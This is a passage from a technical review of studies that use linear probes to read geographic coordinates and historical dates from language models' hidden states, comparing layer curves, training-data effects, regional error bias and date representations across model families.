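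An example from De Sabbata and colleagues shows why the whole name matters. Loughborough is a market town near Leicester, but Loughborough Lake is in Canada. If the tokenizer keeps "Lake" as one token, the layer-0 vector at this position is the same for every name that ends in "Lake". Attention then adds information from "Loughborough", after which an MLP can add what the model learned about this particular lake, such as its country. R² rises as more names reach this stage and levels off when the later layers add little.

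The evidence for this account is indirect. Gurnee and Tegmark expect that the components behind other kinds of factual recall also build these representations, but don't test this. The drop in R² for names in capital letters fits the account, but random tokens before the name lower R² even more, even though they leave the name intact.

The structure of a transformer offers a more direct test. The residual stream is a running total, so the hidden state after layer $L$ is a sum of the input vector, the attention outputs $a^{(l)}$ and the MLP outputs $m^{(l)}$. A linear probe with weights $w$ splits in the same way:

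$$w \cdot x^{(L)} = w \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} w \cdot a^{(l)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} w \cdot m^{(l)}$$

This gives the degrees of latitude that each step contributes to a prediction, leaving aside the probe's constant term. If the account is right, MLP steps in the early-to-middle layers should contribute most of the difference between the predicted latitude of Loughborough Lake and those of other lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark do not report such a breakdown.

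### What a probe can read before any processing

The original curves begin at layer 1, after the first round of attention, so they don't show how much a probe can predict from the input vectors alone. Barenholtz added layer 0, the input vector of the last token. He also averaged the input vectors of all the tokens in a name, which gives the probe every piece of the name without any processing by the model. The table compares R² for both inputs with R² at the layer he selected for each model and target.

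| Model | What the probe receives | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | last token, layer 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| | average of all input vectors | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| | last token, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | last token, layer 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| | average of all input vectors | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| | last token, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

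For places, layer 0 already gives more than half of the R² that either model reaches later, but this comparison understates the contribution of the later layers. In Llama-2-7B, the unexplained variance falls from about half at layer 0 to 0.12 in later layers, which cuts the typical error roughly in half.

The score at layer 0 reflects only what the last token reveals, because the probe predicts the same location for all names that end in the same token. If a name ends in the token "shire", for instance, a point in England is a good guess on the scale of the world, but it doesn't help distinguish one shire from another. Within countries, the correlation with latitude at layer 0 is only about 0.1 in both models.

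A probe can score well at layer 0 even if the input vectors contain no geography. With thousands of columns, a regression can assign separate locations to many tokens as long as their vectors differ, and random vectors would differ too. Garg lists this among the known problems with raw probe scores, citing studies in which untrained, random encoders supported high accuracy. Refitting the probe with a random vector for each token would show how much of the 0.5 comes from the identity of the last token and how much from what training put into its vector.

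Averaging the input vectors shows how much a probe gains from having all the pieces of a name. For places, averaging raises R² by 0.02 to 0.04 over layer 0, about a tenth of the total rise from layer 0 to the selected layer. For year of death, the gain is 0.18 to 0.21, about half of the total rise. A plausible reason for the difference is that the last token of a person's name is often just the end of a surname, while the average also includes the first name, which can hint at an era.

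Barenholtz concludes that most of the rise comes from processing in context and only part from joining the pieces of a name. This seems right for places, but averaging the pieces' vectors is a poor stand-in for how a model joins them. The average for "Loughborough Lake" mixes a vector typical of lakes with vectors that probably point to England. A model can place the lake in Canada only if it treats the combination as a name of its own. The table therefore shows that the pieces are not enough by themselves, but not how the rest of the rise divides between recognising the combination and recalling facts about it.

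At layer 0 and with averaged input, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B are within 0.03 of each other on every target, and Pythia is slightly ahead at layer 0. Llama takes the lead only after the model's layers process the input, so its advantage doesn't come from better input vectors.

The layers mostly add coarse information about place and time. From layer 0 to the selected layer of Llama-2-7B, the correlation with latitude rises from 0.36 to 0.80 within continents and from 0.10 to 0.35 within countries. Among people who died in the same century, the correlation with year of death rises only from 0.05 to 0.12.

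Subtracting one layer's R² from another's can also understate what the later layer adds, because that layer may have lost some of what the probe could read at layer 0. Garg describes a method called conditional probing that avoids this problem. The researcher fits one probe to the layer-0 vector $x^{(0)}$ alone and another to the two vectors joined together, and reports the gain:

$$R^2(x^{(0)}, x^{(L)}) - R^2(x^{(0)})$$

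Suppose the baseline has an R² of 0.50, a middle layer has 0.76, and the joined vectors have 0.80. The layer then adds 0.30 to the baseline (0.80 − 0.50), not 0.26 (0.76 − 0.50).

### Why studies disagree about the best layer

Godey and colleagues report that the best layer is generally the last one. Barenholtz selected layer 24 of 32 for places in both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. For year of death, he selected layer 24 in Llama but layer 28 in Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark did not look for a best layer and used 60% depth, which is layer 19 in a 32-layer model. Taken literally, these reports conflict, and Barenholtz's choices might suggest that Pythia processes dates later than places.

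On a plateau, such differences mean very little. In a separate experiment, Barenholtz fixed the layer at 19 and also reported scores for a random split of the names. Pythia-2.8B scored 0.75 for latitude, 0.79 for longitude and 0.68 for year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89, 0.89 and 0.78. All six scores are within 0.02 of those at the selected layers. The test names differed, so even these small gaps may be due to chance.

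When many layers score almost the same, chance differences in the test names decide which one scores highest. Suppose layers 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 score 0.820, 0.874, 0.878, 0.880 and 0.879. Layer 24 is the best, but a slightly different set of names could easily put layer 20 or 28 ahead. A more stable summary would be the first layer within 0.01 of the maximum, here layer 16. It would also come closer to answering most readers' question of how early the information becomes available.

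Barenholtz compared only layers 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 19, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Layer 24 did better than layers 20 and 28, but layer 22 or 23 might have done better than layer 24. The last layer was among his candidates and was not the best, which differs from the general pattern that Godey and colleagues describe. But they put the names in a question and included many much smaller models, and their word "generally" allows for exceptions. Neither study lists its scores layer by layer, so the margin between the last layer and the best one could be tiny.

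Picking the layer with the highest test score also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose ten layers have the same true R² of 0.75, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005. If these errors are independent, the highest score will average about 0.758, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. With 40 such layers, as in the second half of Llama-2-70B, it would average about 0.761. Deep models would therefore get a small advantage from having more layers to choose from, which could be mistaken for a benefit of size. In practice the advantage is smaller, because neighbouring layers share most of their content and make similar errors on the same names.

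Choosing the layer on the same names used for the final score can inflate that score. Barenholtz avoided this by choosing the layer on names not used in the final score. Godey and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no separate names for choosing the layer. They had about 7,900 test names, so any inflation in their scores is probably negligible, but it could matter in a study with a few hundred.

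When a probe is tested on a continent it has never seen, its layer should also be chosen without places from that continent. If the names used to choose the layer include African places, for example, Africa has influenced the probe even if the regression never uses an African name. Barenholtz therefore fixed layer 19 in advance when testing on an unseen continent.

### Layer results from newer studies

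De Sabbata and colleagues recorded neurons in Mistral-7B-Instruct at a quarter of the model's depth, at the middle and at the last layer, and they give examples of spatially patterned neurons from all three. One neuron at a quarter depth tracks north-south position in Italy, and one at the middle layer shows nearly the same pattern. At the last layer, the neuron with the strongest spatial pattern has high values for New York State and low values for Pennsylvania, and the prompts name both states. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the final layer returns to local or broad-stroke geography. A few example neurons are weak evidence for that, and without a count of such neurons at each layer, we can't tell where geographic information peaks.

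Chu and colleagues probed five layers in each of their models. The continuous location code had the clearest advantage over digits in the intermediate and later layers. Because these models received the location as input, their curves can't show at which layer coordinates can first be read from a place name.

The closest match to the Llama-2 curves comes from a model in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), which studies models trained on paths through small grids rather than on real places. The paper uses linear probes to predict each point's position on the grid. R² rises steadily through the early layers, levels off around layer 7 and peaks at 0.93 in layer 8. The model has at least 12 layers, so the peak comes no more than two thirds of the way through.

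This similarity weakens the layer curve as evidence for factual recall. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* analyzes hidden states from random walks on unique grids, so the model presumably has to work out positions from the walk rather than recall stored facts about them. If both kinds of processing produce a rise followed by a plateau, the curve's shape is not enough to distinguish them. Supporting the recall account would require an intervention, such as disabling the early MLP steps at the last token and checking whether the location can still be read.

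### What a layer curve leaves open

A rising curve shows that a linear probe can extract more information about the location at one token in later layers. This happens partly because attention brings in the rest of the name and partly because the model's weights turn the name into a form the probe can read more easily. Strictly speaking, the layers can't add information about the location. As Garg notes, citing earlier work, no hidden state can carry more information about a quantity than the model's input does, and a full, unambiguous place name already determines the location for anyone with a gazetteer.

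A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes for individual places, because R² is calculated over thousands of names at once. If a famous city's location became decodable abruptly at layer 6 and an obscure village's at layer 14, with other names in between, the curve would still rise gradually. Separate curves for well-known and obscure places would help to check this.

The plateau is just as ambiguous. Researchers fit a new probe at every layer, so two layers can have the same R² even if they encode the information in different directions. Applying the probe from layer 16 to the hidden states from layer 24 would show whether the directions stay the same. We would also expect a flat curve if the later layers did nothing with the location, because information stays in the residual stream until a later step overwrites it.

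If the model uses the location, it often does so at another token. In "Loughborough Lake is located in the country of", the model predicts the country at "of", several tokens after the name. Later layers can copy the country to that position without changing the hidden state at "Lake", so a curve measured at the name would not show the copying.

Interventions give better evidence of whether a model uses this information. The space and time neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark tested in Llama-2-7B are in layers 18 to 20, shortly after the curves level off. The time neuron that shifted the predicted decades is in layer 19, and they compared its effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer. Some information about dates therefore affects the output through a neuron at this depth. But they found these neurons by looking for weights similar to the probe's direction, which probably favours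 layers close to the one the probe came from. The search could easily miss neurons that use the same information in another format or at another depth.

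## How much does the training text matter, and which places are read worst?

The largest Pythia model in the layer curves has 6.9 billion parameters, almost as many as the smallest Llama-2 model, but Gurnee and Tegmark call the gap between the two families "especially striking". They suspect the cause is the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia. Because of this gap, they ran their remaining experiments only on Llama-2.

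Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two families differ in other ways. Pythia was trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, while Meta has not published the exact mix behind Llama-2. More encyclopedia articles could help, as they may have helped BERT. The training recipes also differ, and the tokenizers split the same text differently, so the two token counts aren't exactly comparable. Barenholtz, who probed both families with identical methods, notes that such a comparison can't separate the effect of corpus size from those of training objective, architecture or hidden-state width.

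The tokenizer is probably not the main cause of the gap between the two families, because they scored almost the same when Barenholtz gave the probe only the averaged input vectors of a name's tokens. The amount of training text can't explain everything either, since R² also rises with model size among the three Llama-2 models, which were all trained on 2 trillion tokens.

A cleaner test would follow one model as it learns. The developers of Pythia and of OLMo, another open family, publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. If Pythia was simply trained on too little text, its R² should still be rising at 300 billion tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark proposed studying checkpoints for a different reason, to find out whether a model first learns separate facts, such as which places are in France, and at some point arranges them into a map, or whether the map forms gradually.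 No study seems to have probed coordinates or dates across the checkpoints of either family.

### How many mentions does a fact need?

The closest evidence comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used eight OLMo checkpoints, taken after 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, and the finished 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They studied 25 kinds of fact instead of coordinates, including a country's largest city, its currency and the country a landmark is in.

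For each kind of fact, they approximated the model's own computation with a linear map

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

where $s$ is the hidden state at the subject's name, and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. A probe would learn $W$ from the correct answers. Merullo and colleagues instead calculated it from the model's derivatives, which measure how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, and averaged these over eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit the hidden state of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, they would try to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is their "causality" score.

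This score correlates at 0.82 with how often, on average, the subject and the answer occur together in the training text, and less strongly with mentions of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average scores exceed 0.9 once the pairs have occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It doesn't matter when in training this happens. Facts that are common enough already have a good linear map after 41 billion tokens.

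If locations behave like these facts, more training text helps by giving rarer places enough mentions. A village that appears with its country 150 times in 300 billion tokens would appear with it 1,000 times in 2 trillion tokens of similar text, while Paris would have enough mentions in either case. The gap between Llama-2 and Pythia should then be widest for obscure places and almost vanish for famous ones. The thresholds also suggest why size helps even when the text stays the same, since OLMo-7B needs about a quarter as many mentions as OLMo-1B. Three models are too few to establish this, and the thresholds are averages over a whole kind of fact, so they can't be used to work out how many mentions a single village needs.

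A linear probe may also miss some of what a model knows about rare things. OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt includes a few examples, but the causality score for a linear map is only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times in the training text. The model evidently recalls many of these facts without a single linear map that works for all of them. If it stores the locations of obscure villages in a similar way, a low R² for them would partly reflect how the locations are stored rather than whether the model knows them.

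It's also unclear how far text about neighbouring places can make up for missing mentions of a place. Chu and colleagues trained their models on Airbnb listings from some parts of the two cities and tested them on the rest. Models given coordinates as written digits were best at reproducing descriptions from training, but models given a continuous location code did better in the regions left out. The models given digits seem to have learned much of this place by place.

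### Counting countries instead of places

Godey and colleagues looked for a link between how often a country's name appears in the training text and the error of a coordinate probe. They used the Pythia models because their training data, The Pile, is public. They searched 3.5 million samples from it for the exact names of the countries in the world dataset and found 15 million matches, covering 98% of the countries.

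Godey and colleagues counted country names because counting the names of the places themselves would have been unreliable. A simple search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, also finds the ordinary English word. Software can try to work out which meaning is meant, but they wanted to avoid the computation this would take on so much text and any bias it might introduce. Counting countries reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since Georgia is also an American state and Jordan is also a personal name. It also gives Paris and the smallest French village the same count.

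They then correlated several factors with the squared error for each place, at several Pythia sizes. Places in countries with more mentions have lower errors, but the correlation is mild, and in the smallest model it is not statistically significant. A crude count can easily hide a stronger relationship. But all the places in a country share one count, so thousands of places provide much less evidence than the same number of independent data points would.

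The population of a place does not correlate with its error. This surprised Godey and colleagues because a country's population does correlate with how often its name appears in The Pile, at 0.52. They conclude that the text roughly follows where people live but the models' representations do not, so the better geographic knowledge benefits a minority of people. The two correlations are not fully comparable, because the first uses the population of a place and the second uses the population of a country. A large city in a rarely mentioned country has a high population, but the country's population may be low.

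Wealth may be a better guide than population to how often texts mention a country. In *Dataset Geography*, Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021) linked the names in four question-answering datasets to countries and tried to predict how often each country comes up. Gross domestic product explained 51% to 56% of the variance, and population 27% to 40%. These datasets are for training and testing question-answering systems, so they may not resemble the text that language models first learn from. Still, population's correlation of 0.52 in The Pile amounts to 27% of the variance, at the lower end of the same range. Godey and colleagues did not include wealth among their factors.

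### Why southern places have larger errors

With Pythia-1B, errors are largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America. At every model size Godey and colleagues tested, error falls as latitude rises, though the correlation weakens slowly as models get larger. They attribute the differences between regions to bias in the training data.

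Part of the pattern could come from the probe. Whenever hidden states predict a quantity imperfectly, least-squares predictions lie too close to the average, even without a ridge penalty. For a place at latitude $y$, with an average latitude of $\bar{y}$ in the data, the typical prediction is roughly

$$\bar{y} + R^2(y - \bar{y})$$

Suppose the average is 30° north and R² is 0.75. A place at 50° north then gets a typical prediction of 45° north, 5 degrees off. A place at 40° south gets 22.5° south, 17.5 degrees off. The southern place has the larger error because it is further from the average, even if the model encodes both equally well. With an R² of 0.9, the errors fall to 2 and 7 degrees. This systematic part of the error shrinks faster than the random part as R² rises, so latitude should matter less in larger models. Godey and colleagues found this pattern.

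The probe's training data also matters. The world places are unevenly spread, so a probe has more training examples from some regions than from others. Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. With Llama-2-7B, the average proximity error for the missing country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.170. The language model was the same in both cases, so a region's error can more than double merely because the probe wasn't trained on that region. Refitting the probes with equal numbers of places from each region would help show how much of the regional differences comes from the probe and how much from the model.

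### Are larger models more biased?

Godey and colleagues averaged the squared prediction errors within each continent. In the Pythia family, the error falls on every continent as the models grow, but the gap between continents does not narrow significantly, even though maps of the predictions give the impression that larger models catch up in the Southern Hemisphere.

They also computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With $x_i$ as the average squared error in region $i$ and $N$ as the number of regions, they give it as

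$$\mathrm{Gini}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|}{N\sum_i x_i}$$

The usual formula has $2N$ in the denominator. The two versions agree if the sum counts each pair of regions once, but the printed version is twice as large if the sum counts each pair in both orders. The missing factor of 2 doesn't affect whether the coefficient rises or falls. Zero means all regions have the same error, and higher values mean the error is less evenly spread.

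The Gini coefficient rises with model size, both across countries and across continents, and Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more biased. But the coefficient can rise while every region improves. Suppose a small model has average squared errors of 100 in one region and 400 in another, and a larger model has 20 and 200. Counting the pair once, the coefficients are

$$\frac{300}{2 \times 500} = 0.30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{180}{2 \times 220} \approx 0.41$$

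Inequality has risen because the first region's error fell by 80% and the second's by only 50%. The second region's error was four times the first's and is now ten times, although the absolute gap has narrowed from 300 to 180.

Squaring the errors also affects the comparison. If the errors are in degrees, taking the square root gives the typical miss, which falls from 10 to about 4.5 degrees in the first region and from 20 to about 14.1 in the second. The gap between the regions is then 10 degrees for the small model and 9.7 for the large one, so it hardly changes. The same gap therefore grows when measured as a ratio, shrinks in squared errors and stays about the same in degrees.

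Larger models are "more biased" in the sense that errors shrink proportionally more in regions where they are already low. The error in Oceania also falls, so this does not mean that a larger model is worse for people there.

Chance could also raise the coefficient. Some countries have only a few test places, and if the probe places one of them at the location of a namesake on another continent, that country's average error becomes very large. Such mistakes affect the coefficient more when the other errors are small. Shuffling the places among the countries and recalculating the coefficient would show how much inequality to expect from chance at each model size. Godey and colleagues don't report this comparison.

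In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) collected news sentences that mention a given country and others that don't, and found the neurons that best distinguish the two. They then linked countries whose sets of neurons overlap most. With English news, about half of the countries were within two links of a real neighbour in GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM. The study has been cited as evidence that models represent countries of the Global North more accurately, but it did not compare the accuracy for northern and southern countries.

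The imbalance appeared in the models' output. When Faisal and Anastasopoulos prompted the models with country names, about 11.5% of the names in the output that they could link to a country belonged to the United States. The ten most common countries all ranked among the world's 16 most powerful, and in English they took up a larger share of the output than of the news sentences. But the best-connected countries in the networks of neurons were countries such as Serbia and Poland in GPT-2, and Sweden and Slovenia in BLOOM. A model can therefore favour powerful countries in its writing without those countries being the most central in its internal network. This is good evidence of an imbalance in what models write about, but it doesn't show where a coordinate probe makes its largest errors.

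### Training on a world that researchers control

In ordinary text, well-known places differ from obscure ones in much more than how often they appear, so the effect of frequency is hard to isolate. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this problem by generating the whole training corpus. He replaced the names of 5,075 real cities with codes and trained small transformers on geometric statements based on the cities' real positions, such as the distance between two cities. The coordinates never appear in the text.

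Probes could still recover them. In a model trained only on statements about angles, nearby cities first formed clusters while the training loss barely moved, and then a map emerged as the loss fell. The probe's R² began to rise slightly before the model's answers became accurate. The map hardly changed after about the first 15% of training, although the answers kept improving.

If real language models behaved this way, Pythia would form its map early in training, and more text would improve it little. That would count against the token-count explanation. However, Park's corpus covers only the same few thousand cities, while ordinary text keeps adding rare names, so a model could have a stable map of famous places long before it can locate obscure ones.

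The kind of statement in the training text also affected how models arranged cities. Models trained only on distances arranged them in threads, those trained only on angles formed a flat sheet, and those trained only on compass directions formed separate fragments. A linear probe could still read coordinates from most of these models. Models trained on two or three kinds of statement were more alike, even when they had no kind in common. Models trained on different mixes of text can therefore arrange places differently and still give a good R².

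Models trained on routes through New York show a similar limit. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) used up to 4.7 billion tokens of turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides. The models usually found the shortest path between two intersections, but the street maps reconstructed from them looked little like the real one. By contrast, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a highly faithful internal map in a model trained on random walks through Manhattan. The best method decoded 99.6% of the intersections from the hidden states at layer 18 with at least 90% accuracy. The two results are compatible if a model can track its location and still produce directions that don't fit the streets.

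Chance in training also matters. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 copies of a small transformer on a similar corpus of 5,175 cities, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. All reached nearly the same training loss. Yang and Park then trained each copy on a new task about angles, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on groups that mixed the two. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. If full-sized models vary anything like this much, a comparison between one Llama-2 model and one Pythia model partly reflects chance.

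In another experiment, Yang and Park removed every statement from the training text that connected a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. The models then built two separate maps. This makes sense because moving all the cities in the Americas by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, so those distances don't determine the width of the Atlantic. Adding the missing statements after the original training blurred the two maps together without properly joining them, and none of 25 attempts gave good results on mixed groups.

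Real text contains many sentences that connect the continents, so a complete split is unlikely in Llama-2 or Pythia. A partial split is conceivable for regions that are rarely mentioned alongside others. An ordinary coordinate probe might not detect it, because the probe is trained on the true coordinates of both regions and can learn how they relate from those coordinates, even if the model doesn't represent it.

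## Do dates carry over as well as places do?

Dates have had much less follow-up than places. Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 and Pythia on all three of their datasets with dates. Barenholtz repeated the test on year of death but not those on artworks and headlines. Godey and colleagues compared nine model families, but only on the world places, and Chen, De Sabbata and their colleagues also covered only places in their studies of GPT-Neo and Mistral.

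Three other studies cover more models. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) predicted birth and death years from Llama-2, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) predicted release dates from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) predicted birth years from two sizes of Llama 3. For Qwen, OLMo and the older encoders, probes for the dates of people or works are hard to find.

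### The original results for Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes reached these R² values on test items:

| Model | Year of death | Release date of artwork | Date of headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters cuts the unexplained variance by 46% for artworks and 42% for headlines, but by only 23% for year of death, about the same as for world places. One possible reason is that a few people from ancient times dominate the score for year of death. One miss of 1,000 years adds as much squared error as 400 misses of 50 years, so a larger model could date most people better without raising R² much.

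Headlines have the lowest R² but by far the smallest errors in years. If the headlines are spread evenly over 2010 to 2020, their standard deviation is about 3.2 years, and the typical error with Llama-2-7B is about two years. For year of death, Barenholtz found a median error of 95 years with the same model, but those dates span nearly 2,800 years.

Headline dates are read more accurately from the activations at an added full stop, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest this is because models store a summary of the sentence there. In "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", the clue to the year is in the middle, and the last word fits any year. At "Hajj", it is also unclear whether the headline is over. After a full stop, the next word depends on what the whole sentence was about, so collecting the content there probably helps the model predict it.

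The full stop may also help simply by making every headline end in the same token, so that any difference between the hidden states comes from the context. Without it, the states also differ because the headlines end in different words, and the probe has to learn to ignore those differences. Testing another fixed token, such as a comma, would help to separate the two explanations, but Gurnee and Tegmark report results only for the full stop.

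### Why a probe for songs misdates films

Probe weights for places largely carry over from one type of place to another, but weights for release dates carry over less well between types of artwork. With Llama-2-70B, the proximity error rises from 0.159 to 0.271 when the probe's training data leaves out the type of artwork it is tested on. Model size helps little, as the error on the missing type is 0.305 with the 7B model, only 0.034 higher than with the 70B model. Gurnee and Tegmark left out only films or books, because songs make up most of the dataset.

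They note that the rank correlation on the held-out type stays high, and they attribute the low R² to an offset. Suppose a probe predicts 1975, 1995 and 2015 for films from 1960, 1980 and 2000. The order is correct, but each prediction is 15 years late, so R² is only 0.16. For the 1980 and 2000 films, the prediction for the previous film is closer to the true date than the film's own prediction.

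An offset like this can arise because songs, films and books are distributed differently over time. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the largest principal components of the hidden states separate the types of entity, so a probe can easily distinguish songs from books. If the songs in its training data are newer on average than the books, the probe can reduce its error by dating anything song-like a few years later. It then also shifts the dates of films, by an amount that depends on their hidden states. The direction for "later" may therefore be much the same for all three types, and a handful of dated films might correct the offset.

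### Birth years in Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon

Heinzerling and Inui offer the best comparison of dates with places across model families, because they used one method for both. For each property, they took 1,000 well-known entities from Wikidata and asked the model about each one, with questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?". They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name, 30% of the way through the layers.

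Their probe was partial least squares, a linear regression that first looks for a few directions in the hidden states that vary together with the target. Leaving aside the averages, the prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = X W C^\top$$

where $X$ holds the hidden states, the $k$ columns of $W$ pick out the directions, and $C$ holds the weight of each direction. The table gives the best R² over different values of $k$.

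| Model | Year of birth | Year of death | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Dates carry over to Mistral at least as well as places do: every score is within 0.05 of its Llama-2-7B value, and the date scores drop least. All four scores are lower with Falcon, and the score for year of death drops most. Two to six directions are enough to reach 95% of the score in every case.

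These values aren't directly comparable with Gurnee and Tegmark's, because Heinzerling and Inui's probe predicts the year the model outputs. If the model incorrectly outputs 1700 as a painter's birth year, the probe should predict 1700. A high R² therefore means that the probe can predict the model's later answer from the hidden state at the name, whether or not that answer is correct.

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the model uses these directions by adding multiples of one direction to the hidden states around the name and asking for the year again. Llama-2-13B normally gives Karl Popper's year of birth correctly as 1902. As the multiple of one direction changed, its answer moved in uneven steps from 1880 to 2012. Across 100 people not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the multiple added and the stated year of birth was 0.84. For longitude, it was only 0.55.

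The directions are not specific to one property, though. Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, which makes sense because few people live past 100. But in Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the target property and 0.53 for other properties. The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.85 against 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may partly rely on a general direction for small and large numbers. If so, some of what a date probe picks up in that model is not specific to time.

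### Llama 3 and Gemma

Bai and colleagues used the existing dataset of artworks and asked instruction-tuned models questions such as "What is the release date of X?". Their ridge probes had a root-mean-square error of 7.3 years for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.2 years for Gemma-2-9B, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.84. An error of 7.3 years corresponds to an R² of about 0.87 if the works are spread evenly over 1950 to 2020, but only 0.76 if their standard deviation is 15 years. In either case, the result for Llama-3.1-8B is similar to those for Llama-2.

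Within periods of five years, Bai and colleagues found rank correlations below 0.3, and they conclude that the model encodes time in relative terms instead of exact ones. Plain imprecision could explain this just as well. Works spread evenly over five calendar years have a standard deviation of about 1.4 years. If the probe's errors are random and typically 7.3 years, the expected correlation is about

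$$\frac{1.4}{\sqrt{1.4^2 + 7.3^2}} \approx 0.19$$

Given the probe's overall error, we would therefore expect a low score over five years, and we can learn little from it about how the model stores dates.

Bai and colleagues also found that instructions can make a probe's dates less accurate. When they told Llama to play a historical figure and asked about the years of US presidents' terms, the probe's typical error rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.996 to 0.974. They suggest that role-play adds an offset to the model's dates. This offset would have to differ between characters, because they fitted a new probe for role-play, which would absorb any offset common to all of them. For artworks, the error rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years.

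AlQuabeh and colleagues asked Llama 3 models for celebrities' birth years and kept only the correct answers. They fitted partial least squares to the hidden state at the question mark. With a single direction, the rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.03 for Llama-3.2-1B. They attribute the low value to a lack of structure in how the smaller model represents early birth years.

The test includes only people the smaller model dated correctly, so ignorance of the years can't explain the 0.03. The model may need several directions to represent the years, as Heinzerling and Inui's models did, or there may have been too few correct answers left to fit a probe well. The 0.84 comes from layer 29 of 32, at a point where the model is about to write its answer, so the probe may be picking up the digits of that answer rather than a date the model had already retrieved at the name.

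Related work on Qwen concerns years written in the prompt. *The Other Mind* (2025) probes Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models for the distance between two written years. In the later layers of several of the larger models, the hidden states also reflect how many digits differ between the years. By that measure, 1999 is closer to 1909 than to 2000. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly fits a linear regression to written years from 1990 to 2024 in five languages. A model can do well on such tests by processing the written number, without recalling when anything happened.

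### Ordering texts without a trained probe

Feuerstein and colleagues rank the whole-text vectors of commercial embedding models along an axis from early texts to late ones. They build the axis from $K$ pairs of "seed" texts, each with a late text $p_i$ and an early text $q_i$, and score a new text $c$ by its cosine similarity to the axis:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i - q_i), \qquad s(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\|c\|\,\|d\|}$$

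If $c$ has length 1, this equals

$$s(c) = \frac{\sum_i c \cdot p_i - \sum_i c \cdot q_i}{\|d\|}$$

so a text gets a high score when it resembles the late seeds more than the early ones. With no weights to fit, this method has much less room to memorise the data than a ridge probe.

The three seed pairs for the State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 came from the two ends of the period. The table gives Kendall's τ between the ranking and the true order.

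| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 | ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republican presidents | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democratic presidents | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A τ of 0.79 means about 90% of pairs of speeches are in the right order. The scores were unstable with a single seed pair.

These values are less impressive than they look, because each president gives several speeches in a row. Assuming one speech a year, 403 of the 496 pairs of speeches are by two different presidents. A method that put the presidents in the right order but shuffled each president's speeches would have a τ of 403/496, or 0.81, on average. Recognising who is speaking and knowing the order of the presidents would therefore be enough to match the best result on the full set.

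For the Democratic presidents, Clinton and Obama, the same shuffling would give a τ of only 0.53, so the reported 0.71 and 0.80 could reflect real order within a presidency. But six of these sixteen speeches are seeds, and Feuerstein and colleagues don't say whether they left them out of the ranking, as they did with the seeds in their news data. If the seeds stayed in and landed at the two ends, τ would reach 0.78 even with each president's other speeches in random order.

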